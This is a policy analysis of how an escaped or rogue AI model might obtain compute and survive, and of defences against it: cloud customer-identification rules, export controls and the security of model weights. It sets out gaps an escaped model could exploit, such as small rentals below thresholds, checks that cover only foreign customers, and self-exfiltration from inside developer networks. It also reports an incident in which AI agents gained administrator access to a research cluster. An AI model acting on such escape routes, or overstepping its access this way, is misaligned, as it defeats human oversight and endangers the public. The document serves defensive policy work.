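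Others thought that getting a few known companies to slow down might be much easier than cutting off every rogue AI. One participant guessed that having powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Another thought that AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down fully even with a concerted global effort, but didn't claim that this alone would let them take over or cause significant damage.

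If rogue AIs had held 0.1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, they would have had 20,000 chips, a little over 1% of what OpenAI was using. They would have had no realistic chance of overtaking OpenAI by training better models. But 20,000 chips could hold 570 copies of K3, enough for outside redundancy if the copies were spread among a few dozen unrelated owners.

So the argument about falling behind has little bearing on rogue AIs that only need to survive and do harm. It also depends on those developers' own AIs being on our side. If they aren't, the AIs with the hardware advantage may also be outside human control.

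### How the minimum changes over time

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling quickly, although the best measurements are of price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

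The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies with the task, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study with a wider spread, in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

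A 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean that a model needs one thirteenth as many chips, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, providers serve more customers at once, or competition cuts into profits. Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the steep early decline comes from companies briefly charging a premium for a new ability. Smaller models and more compact number formats reduce the memory that one copy takes up, but these other causes of lower prices don't.

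A more direct measure is how long frontier ability takes to reach a single consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less on several measures, including exam-style benchmarks and people's ratings of chatbot answers. The largest gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory, around a fiftieth of what K3's released weights need. If the pattern holds, a model that fits on such a card will match K3's scores by about summer 2027.

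It is less clear whether the small model would match K3 at everything else. A small model can't store as many facts, and a good exam score doesn't show that a model can keep a long project going when things go wrong, which it would have to do to survive without human help. But if small models do catch up on such work, the concentration of data center chips will stop mattering for that level of ability, because small models can run on gaming cards, which huge numbers of people own and which aren't included in the 20 million.

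By contrast, *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year as they grow. Moonshot's Kimi K2 line started at about 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, and its successor, K3, had 2.8 trillion a year later. A model that escapes soon after its developer builds it will therefore need data center hardware, and the scarcity of chips will limit it most while its abilities are new. Even so, the number of chips each copy needs may not rise much, since a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100.

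### Do open-weight models make the question moot?

Anyone can already download K3. If open-weight models like it are almost as good as closed ones, people who want a rogue AI can start one themselves, and an open-weight model that can replicate doesn't need to escape first. It may therefore seem pointless to worry about whether a closed model could find somewhere to run.

Open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed it by about four months since January on its index of general capabilities, a gap about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

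Hacking ability is probably more relevant to replication than general ability, and the lag there seems slightly longer. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months.

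It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so by its measure open-weight models were catching up. But Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

The models' relative performance also varies a lot between benchmarks, which a single number doesn't show. In Moonshot AI's own tests, K3 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark of command-line work (88.3 vs. 88.0) but much lower on a broad exam of expert knowledge (43.5 vs. 53.3).

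A model a few months behind the frontier can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was one of the models that completed Anthropic's simplified replication tests.

The objection is strong as an argument about containment. If a closed model gained the ability to sustain itself in the wild, an open-weight model would probably have the same ability within about half a year, as long as developers kept publishing their best weights. Containing the closed model would keep that particular ability out of the wild only for those months.

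The objection is much weaker when applied to chips, because an open-weight model needs hardware too. K3 needs 20 to 35 chips whether it escapes or someone downloads it, so a shortage of chips limits the size of a rogue population either way.

The newest closed model can always do things that no open-weight model can. Containing each new model gives software makers a few months' warning, which may let them fix weaknesses before an uncontrolled AI can exploit them.

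Published estimates of the lag also leave out unreleased models, which developers use internally before release. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version did most of the team's optimisation of low-level GPU code. If closed developers do the same, their strongest model may be unreleased. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after that. If the model escaped on its first day of internal use, its abilities would be outside anyone's control seven months before open-weight models matched them.

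## Customer identification rules for rented computing

Cloud companies routinely fill orders for 20 to 35 chips, so concentrated ownership won't keep an escaped model from running unless the owners know whom they are renting to. The United States has no general rule requiring them to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024, but it seems never to have taken effect. A narrower rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Officials wrote both rules with foreign hackers and governments in mind, so if either one stops an AI, it will be partly by luck.

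### What the 2024 proposal would have required

Companies that rent out computing already collect some details about their customers. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 which details, commenters said there was no standard set, but providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Neither is good evidence of who the customer is. Customer identification rules, also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require providers to verify who is behind an account, keep the evidence and report to the authorities.

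The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Commerce Department's export control agency, was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. It directed Commerce to make US providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended this duty to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

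The proposal covered any service that offers processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A provider would first have had to determine whether a customer was American. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to check its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. If the customer and any beneficial owners were all American, the provider would have had nothing more to do.

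The provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and the IP addresses from which they used the account. It would then have checked these against documents or other sources until it had "a reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. Each provider would have needed a written program that said when to refuse an account if the check failed, when to allow restricted use while it was still trying to verify the customer, and when to close an existing account. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

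Resellers buy computing from a provider and rent it out under their own name, so the original provider may not know who the final customer is. The proposal would have made American resellers follow the same rules as other providers. Foreign resellers would have had to run their own identity checks, and the US provider would have had to make sure they did. If a provider knew that a reseller hadn't fixed a problem, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

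Providers also had to certify their programs to the Commerce Department every year and report how many foreign accounts belonged to customers they couldn't verify. A violation could cost $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a deliberate one could lead to 20 years in prison.

Under a separate duty to report AI training, a provider would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department after learning that a foreign customer's deal could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for hacking. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated amount of computation, the expected dates and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected the model's weights, and any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the past four years.

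Evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" was one of the abilities that could bring a model within the proposal's definitions. This ability was only a reason to report the model's training, and nobody would have had to report that one was running.

### What became of the proposal

In March 2025, almost 11 months after the deadline for comments, the AGORA entry still listed the rule as proposed. If it had been made final, providers would have had up to a year to comply, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. By March 2025, Trump had also returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers, but the identity checks were based on Trump's own order from 2021.

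The November 2026 rule does not finalize the proposal. It has a different docket and amends the export control regulations, whereas the proposal would have added a section to a separate set of Commerce Department rules on technology supply chains. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal or left it unfinished.

### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

Export controls used to cover physical chips but not remote access to them. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power didn't count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country.

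The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that exception. Suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no defence.

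Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule doesn't list details to collect, but it is hard to follow without knowing one's customers. The bureau says that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that start later need one when they start. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

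The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units (2,000 × 8), so the threshold is about 750 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the threshold applies to the total across data centers linked to work as one.

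The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Those reports may be the most useful part of the rule for dealing with escaped AI, since they should give the authorities a better record of who holds chips in these countries, where many chips have been hard to trace.

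At the same time, the bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and put export controls on some model weights.

Export policy has also introduced identification duties. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on the checks it expected companies to make before supplying advanced chips to a new customer or dealing with a cloud provider. One warning sign, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, was a buyer who gave no final delivery address. The bureau went further in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, which it had begun to consider for sale to China case by case. The recipient must use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users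 with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. American export law therefore requires some Chinese companies to check their cloud customers more carefully than most American cloud companies have to.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an early 2026 post by the data center contractor Introl. The bill would extend export controls to remote use of chips, giving rules like November's a firmer legal basis than a reinterpretation by the agency. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

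Other countries have only partly similar rules. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, duties to identify customers come mostly from money-laundering law, which covers businesses such as banks, casinos and estate agents, but not cloud companies as such. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required real-name registration for services such as internet access and messaging. That gives the authorities a name for most users, but the law wasn't designed for large rentals of AI chips either.

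### How well the rules fit an escaped model

The two American rules differ most in which customers and which sizes of rental they cover.

| | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Data centers and chip exporters worldwide |
| Which customers matter | Foreign people and companies | Companies based, or with a parent based, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo |
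| Smallest rental covered | No minimum for identity checks | About 750 H100s |
| Running a trained model | Identity checks apply, but reports cover only training | Counts towards the threshold |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently never finalised | In force |

The November rule does little directly against an escaped model. A copy of Kimi K3 needs 20 to 35 H100s, so the rule's threshold of 750 H100s is enough for at least 21 copies. That threshold suits the rule's purpose, which is to stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to build or run advanced AI on a large scale. An escaped model, however, needs only small rentals to run backup copies elsewhere.

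The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would have fitted much better because they had no minimum size. But they applied only to foreign customers, which makes sense for stopping foreign hackers but much less for stopping an escaped model, which has no nationality. Any account the model used would be in the name of a real or invented person or company, and the strict checks would apply only if that name was foreign.

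Kelley Drye notes that the proposal also didn't cover foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies or foreign cloud companies with no American connection. Nor does an identification rule for cloud companies cover hardware that its owner doesn't rent out, such as a university's cluster or a company's own servers. An escaped model that breaks into those machines never applies for an account, so the barrier it faces is the owner's computer security.

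Even a perfect identity check establishes only who opened an account, not what the account is running or whether the customer still controls it. The proposal called for periodic re-verification of the customer's details, but these would still be correct if something else had taken over the account.

Identity checks still offer some protection against an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models couldn't reliably pass them, at least on evidence up to late 2025. The checks also create records that help with removal even when they fail to keep a rogue copy out. If a provider finds such a copy, investigators can start from the verified name and payment trail, which may lead them to other accounts.

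Identity checks can delay a false applicant for longer if providers share what they learn. Suppose each provider turns away 95% of false applications. If 20 providers each judge one application independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If providers warn each other about the applicants they refuse, the chance could be much lower. Concentration helps because five large companies can exchange warnings more easily than several hundred small ones. The 2024 proposal encouraged sharing by offering providers that joined a data-sharing consortium a better chance of an exemption from the identity checks. It would also have required providers to tell the Commerce Department how they would keep customers who failed verification from opening new accounts.

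To get the exemption, a provider needed a program to detect and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and warnings from victims or the police. The exemption may suit the problem of escaped AI better than the main rule, since it required providers to pay attention to how accounts were used after they were opened. However, an exempt provider could have stopped collecting the verified names that investigators would need later.

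### What banks' experience suggests

The 2024 proposal took much of its design from banking. American banks have had to run customer identification programs since 2003, and the "reasonable belief" standard comes from their rules. Banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, while the proposal would require two.

Banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones as well as identify their customers, because a launderer may have genuine papers or use somebody else's account. TD Bank's accounts all had named holders, but that was little help without monitoring. Prosecutors in the United States found that the bank had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, while criminals moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

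Cloud companies would find the second part harder than banks do. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a bank can compare it with the customer's income. A cloud company has no similar benchmark for a server running an AI model, and many customers pay for cloud computing on the understanding that the provider won't look inside their servers.

The banking rules have also had to expand as money moved to new kinds of companies. Stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, let people hold and send dollars outside the banks. In June 2026, five US agencies jointly proposed customer identification rules for companies that issue them, according to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). A rule for large cloud companies would probably need similar extensions, since computing power is also moving to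 newer and smaller providers.

Most countries have adopted broadly similar standards against money laundering, and a bank that ignores them risks losing its access to dollars. No international body sets comparable standards for renting out chips. The closest equivalent to the banking penalty is a warning in the November rule that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

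### The arguments over stricter checks

Feldgoise and Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks in the 2024 proposal as "an important step" despite their limitations. They were more cautious about the reports on AI training, and advised the government to wait until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Many 2021 commenters also wanted record-keeping rules to cover a broad range of services, and some opposed any exemptions.

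Industry groups opposed the identity checks, though they mostly shared the aim. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, agreed that foreign hackers shouldn't be able to exploit American cloud services. But its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Some of the 2021 commenters had expected identity checks to be ineffective because serious hackers know how to avoid them.

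That argument is weaker for AI than for hackers, at least for now. A state's hackers have passports, front companies and years of practice, all of which a newly escaped model would lack unless people helped it. A check that barely slows down a foreign intelligence service might therefore still stop the model. This difference will shrink as models get better at impersonating people.

Privacy is the objection that better technology is least likely to remove. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on people worldwide who value the privacy and security of their data. SIIA (2024), a software industry association writing with several others, warned that the checks could erode trust in American providers abroad. It preferred the alternative program based on red flags and voluntary work on best practices. A database of verified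 names and payment details is also a target for thieves, and it would be valuable to an AI looking for identities to use. The proposal required providers to restrict access to these records, with encryption among the suggested methods.

The cost of checking is only slightly easier to estimate. The Commerce Department assumed that each new foreign account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, and that designing a program would cost a provider $9,440. It estimated that the rules would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. DataBreachToday reported a total cost of up to $170 million a year.

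That upper figure is probably too high for resellers, because it includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, and the department thought that most of them don't resell computing at all. But it is probably too low for the largest cloud companies, because it is based on no company opening more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year, and they must open far more. If 25 providers each opened 100,000, the checks alone would cost $97 million at $39 each, although big companies would surely automate much of the work.

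Either way, the cost is small. At $170 million, it would be less than 0.02% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies spend on AI chips and data centers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the hardware for one copy of K3 rents for at least $40 an hour, about the cost of one $39 check. The burden would fall mainly on small accounts, such as a student's website, which could earn the provider less than $39 a year. Few of those accounts use AI chips, so a rule limited to AI hardware would exempt most of them.

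Some of the 2021 commenters expected American providers to lose business to foreign ones if the government could cut off customers from particular countries. A company that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips would probably struggle to leave, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and spare capacity elsewhere is scarce. But a customer that needs only 35 chips can find them in many countries. Concentration therefore makes identity checks most effective against the largest customers, whereas an escaped model would start out as a very small customer.

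## Security of model weights and the partners that hold them

Customer checks matter only once a model's weights have left the developer. Until then, preventing escape depends on the security of the developer and of every cloud company that holds a copy. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had permanently leaked by 2024. People leaked those models, and a model that tried to copy itself out would face defences that developers built mostly to stop people.

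### RAND's five levels

The same study introduced the scale that developers and governments still use to describe weight security. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one class of attacker, which RAND defines by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough limits of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
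| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary work | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, to decide which defences belong at each level. The experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. If a method scored above 1 for some class, the defence against it went into that class's level. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for states.

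The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about states. RAND thinks the ratings may be too low, partly because states keep their best methods secret. Many of the national security experts said most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The five levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They don't cover tampering with a model, misuse of legitimate access to it, or what to do after the weights have been taken. A developer could therefore reach SL5, and an AI agent could still do damage through an internet connection the developer gave it.

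RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out five similar levels for research know-how, which is harder to guard because a short conversation can give it away. Someone who steals the weights can run the model, but they need the know-how to build its successor. Another group is trying to turn the top level of the original scale into a technical standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip providers and data center operators.

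### An attacker that starts inside

An AI model doesn't fit neatly into any of RAND's classes of attacker, because each class can do everything the weaker ones can, while a model may be as good as a state agency at one thing and worse than an amateur at another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. RAND's experts had disagreed widely about which attackers could get such flaws in large numbers. But Astra can't physically enter a building, which a good part of RAND's list involves.

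The limits on labour also constrain an AI less. A hundred people working for a year put in about 200,000 hours, which a thousand AI agents running day and night would match in a little over eight days. An agent doesn't always get as much done in an hour as an expert, and states also have assets that labour can't quickly replace, such as spies already in place and access to communications networks. But a rogue deployment with enough chips could do a year of an SL4 attacker's computer work before the developer's next monthly security review.

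A model uses its weights to produce answers, but it never needs to read the files that store them, so it can run on a server without being able to copy those files. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require reading the files either, so developers can protect the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. When an agent writes code, the developer can run that code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer away from the weights. Self-exfiltration would therefore normally require a break-in, though one that starts inside the developer's network. Agents got a long way from that starting point in the July 2026 incident, gaining full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, among other things, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

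The size of the weight files also helps protect them. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. If a developer let only 10 gigabytes a day out of the systems that hold the weights, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3's released files would take 156 days. This protection weakens as smaller models catch up with the abilities of today's large ones.

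An AI agent with staff permissions is most like a human insider. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but some of the usual defences against them, such as background checks and the threat of prison, have no effect on a model. Requiring a second approval for access to the weights works against both human insiders and models, as long as the approver isn't another copy of the same model. Developers can also monitor and test a model in ways no employee would accept, such as recording everything it does, reading its written reasoning, and testing thousands of copies in fake situations.

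Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". It is not publicly known how far a model could get into the company's systems today. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pressed the company to say which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

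### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can either stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It has made some further commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

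Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, which are defined on the company's own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic introduced these measures with Claude Opus 4. The aim is to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise this for the best-funded states. In 2024, it had described its planned controls in general terms, including temporary instead of permanent access to weights, approval by more than one person, and central logs.

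Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it took effect. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop, and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics replied that the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff, depending on how many could reach the systems that process weights. Anthropic wrote the exclusion with people in mind, but an AI agent working on those systems has much the same access as the excluded insiders.

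Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. But it considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before that deadline, and this is one of the points at which it recommends SL4. Outsiders can't judge how close the completed improvements would come to SL4, because Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

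The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also used RAND's scale. It recommended about SL2 for models that give significant help with cyberattacks and about SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger safeguards as models reach "High" and then "Critical" levels of dangerous ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, noted that a High rating triggered security controls but OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to a Critical one. About 16 months later, Astra reached the Critical level for hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

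By then OpenAI had already changed how it trains and tests models, because of Astra and because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three kinds of change:

- Code that models write now has to run in more strongly isolated sandboxes.
- New network controls should prevent a single compromised program or service from opening a way to the internet or to other internal networks.
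- Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. For Astra they watch every use of tools.

OpenAI also added encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the saved versions of the model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It quarantined the weights of the unreleased model that drove the July incident, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had since deactivated that model. Encryption protects stored files well, but a model can't run while its weights are fully encrypted unless the chips themselves can decrypt them, so the machines that run Astra remain the most sensitive place for its weights.

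Monitoring adds an average of about 20% to the computing power needed for "aspects of training", according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI describes the increase more narrowly, as about 20% of the inference that the monitors watch, with large differences between tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model first makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and then the system adjusts the weights. If the attempts took half of a run's computing power, monitoring them would add about 10% to the run's total.

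OpenAI also lost research time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Many smaller jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to the new environments. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost research time was probably more expensive, but OpenAI has described it only as "great cost and delays".

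### How well outsiders can check

Outside estimates of developers' security levels are scarce and informal. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some SL4 measures. The speaker stressed that none of this was public. The estimate is also a year and a half old, and both the defences and the models have changed a great deal since.

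Outsiders have looked more closely at whether models are likely to try to escape. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 treats self-exfiltration as one of eight routes to catastrophe, and METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the company's case that the risk was low. That case depends on the model's abilities and behaviour as well as on security, so a favourable review isn't a grade on RAND's scale. Not every such report gets an independent review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 report but hadn't.

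Auditors may soon fill part of this gap in the United States. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so they have to choose auditors before they know the standards. How much the audits reveal about weight security will depend on whether the standards cover it and whether anyone publishes the results.

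### The clouds that hold the weights

A developer that rents from the big chip owners has few sites to guard, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far more experience defending data centers than a young AI company does. But *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the same forum, argues that an AI company's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". If a company uses several providers, its weights are at most as secure as the weakest provider.

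The post also argued that Anthropic's commitment to protect its weights against corporate spies must cover spies at the companies that host the weights, some of which develop competing models. Someone at Anthropic disagreed in a reply. They had the impression that the company was well protected against partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, though they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. The exchange didn't settle how many of the partners' employees do have authorised access, or whether Anthropic's standard covers them.

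By the end of 2025, several cloud companies sold access to most of the best-known closed models. The table lists the main public offerings at that time. Its last column names the owners of the machines, who can cut the power or close an account.

| Models | Where customers could use them | Who could switch copies off, besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry | Amazon, Google |
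| GPT (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own service, Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Gemini (Google) | Google's own services, or machines on a customer's own site | Customers, for machines on their sites |
| Grok (xAI) | xAI's own service, Microsoft Azure, Oracle | Microsoft, Oracle |

The number of hosts has grown since then. Anthropic, for one, now also rents data centers from SpaceX, which develops a competing model.

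A cloud company that sells a model doesn't always hold its weights. When Microsoft began offering Claude in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation. On Bedrock, by contrast, Amazon copies each model into accounts that Amazon runs and the model's developer can't enter, according to Amazon's documentation. This keeps customers' conversations private from the developer, but it also means that Anthropic would have to ask Amazon to switch off Bedrock's copies of Claude.

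By Leike's rule of thumb, some authorised copies of Claude are already outside Anthropic's direct control. This is far less worrying than a copy on a stranger's server, because Amazon has a contract with Anthropic and strong reasons to respond quickly. But to stop a model everywhere at once, Anthropic would need several companies, including direct competitors, to act within hours. Neither Anthropic nor its partners have published a plan for this or the results of a drill. Google's offer to run Gemini on customers' own sites goes further by placing the weights of a closed model in buildings that Google doesn't run. Buyers include governments and banks with strict security, so these sites aren't necessarily easy targets, but each one is another place where the weights have to be protected.

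Partners who can use a model but have no access to its weights are a smaller risk, because a developer can quickly revoke their access but can't recover copied weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access had been open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

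Developers could depend less on partners by building their own data centers. Anthropic has begun to do so, and in October 2026 it therefore added physical security and the security of its computing platform to its goals. With its own data centers, it will have fewer outsiders to trust, but it will have to do much of what Amazon and Google do now itself.

### Whether developers can afford high security

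In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's original study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, arguing that AI systems are becoming part of the country's economy and defence and that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous. If so, a developer that stays at SL3 becomes less secure every year.

The technology for SL5 already exists, at least for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that divides a site into strictly separate parts and uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND says developers could build such sites today with proven technology. The sites would have limited outside connections, software that rarely changes, and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials but not for general use.

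Those limits would be much harder to work under in research, where engineers change their software many times a day and run large numbers of experiments that depend on outside code. In May 2026, Anthropic said that after its first discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It then built prototypes and ran real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. By October, Anthropic was planning to put some inference in isolated environments "in the near future", but it hasn't published how much the prototypes reduced productivity.

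So both sides could accept SL5 for some inference and still disagree about research. Research matters more for self-exfiltration because it is where developers train and test their newest models, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Those models also have the longest lead over anything people can download. Secure inference sites would mostly protect models that are already a few months old.

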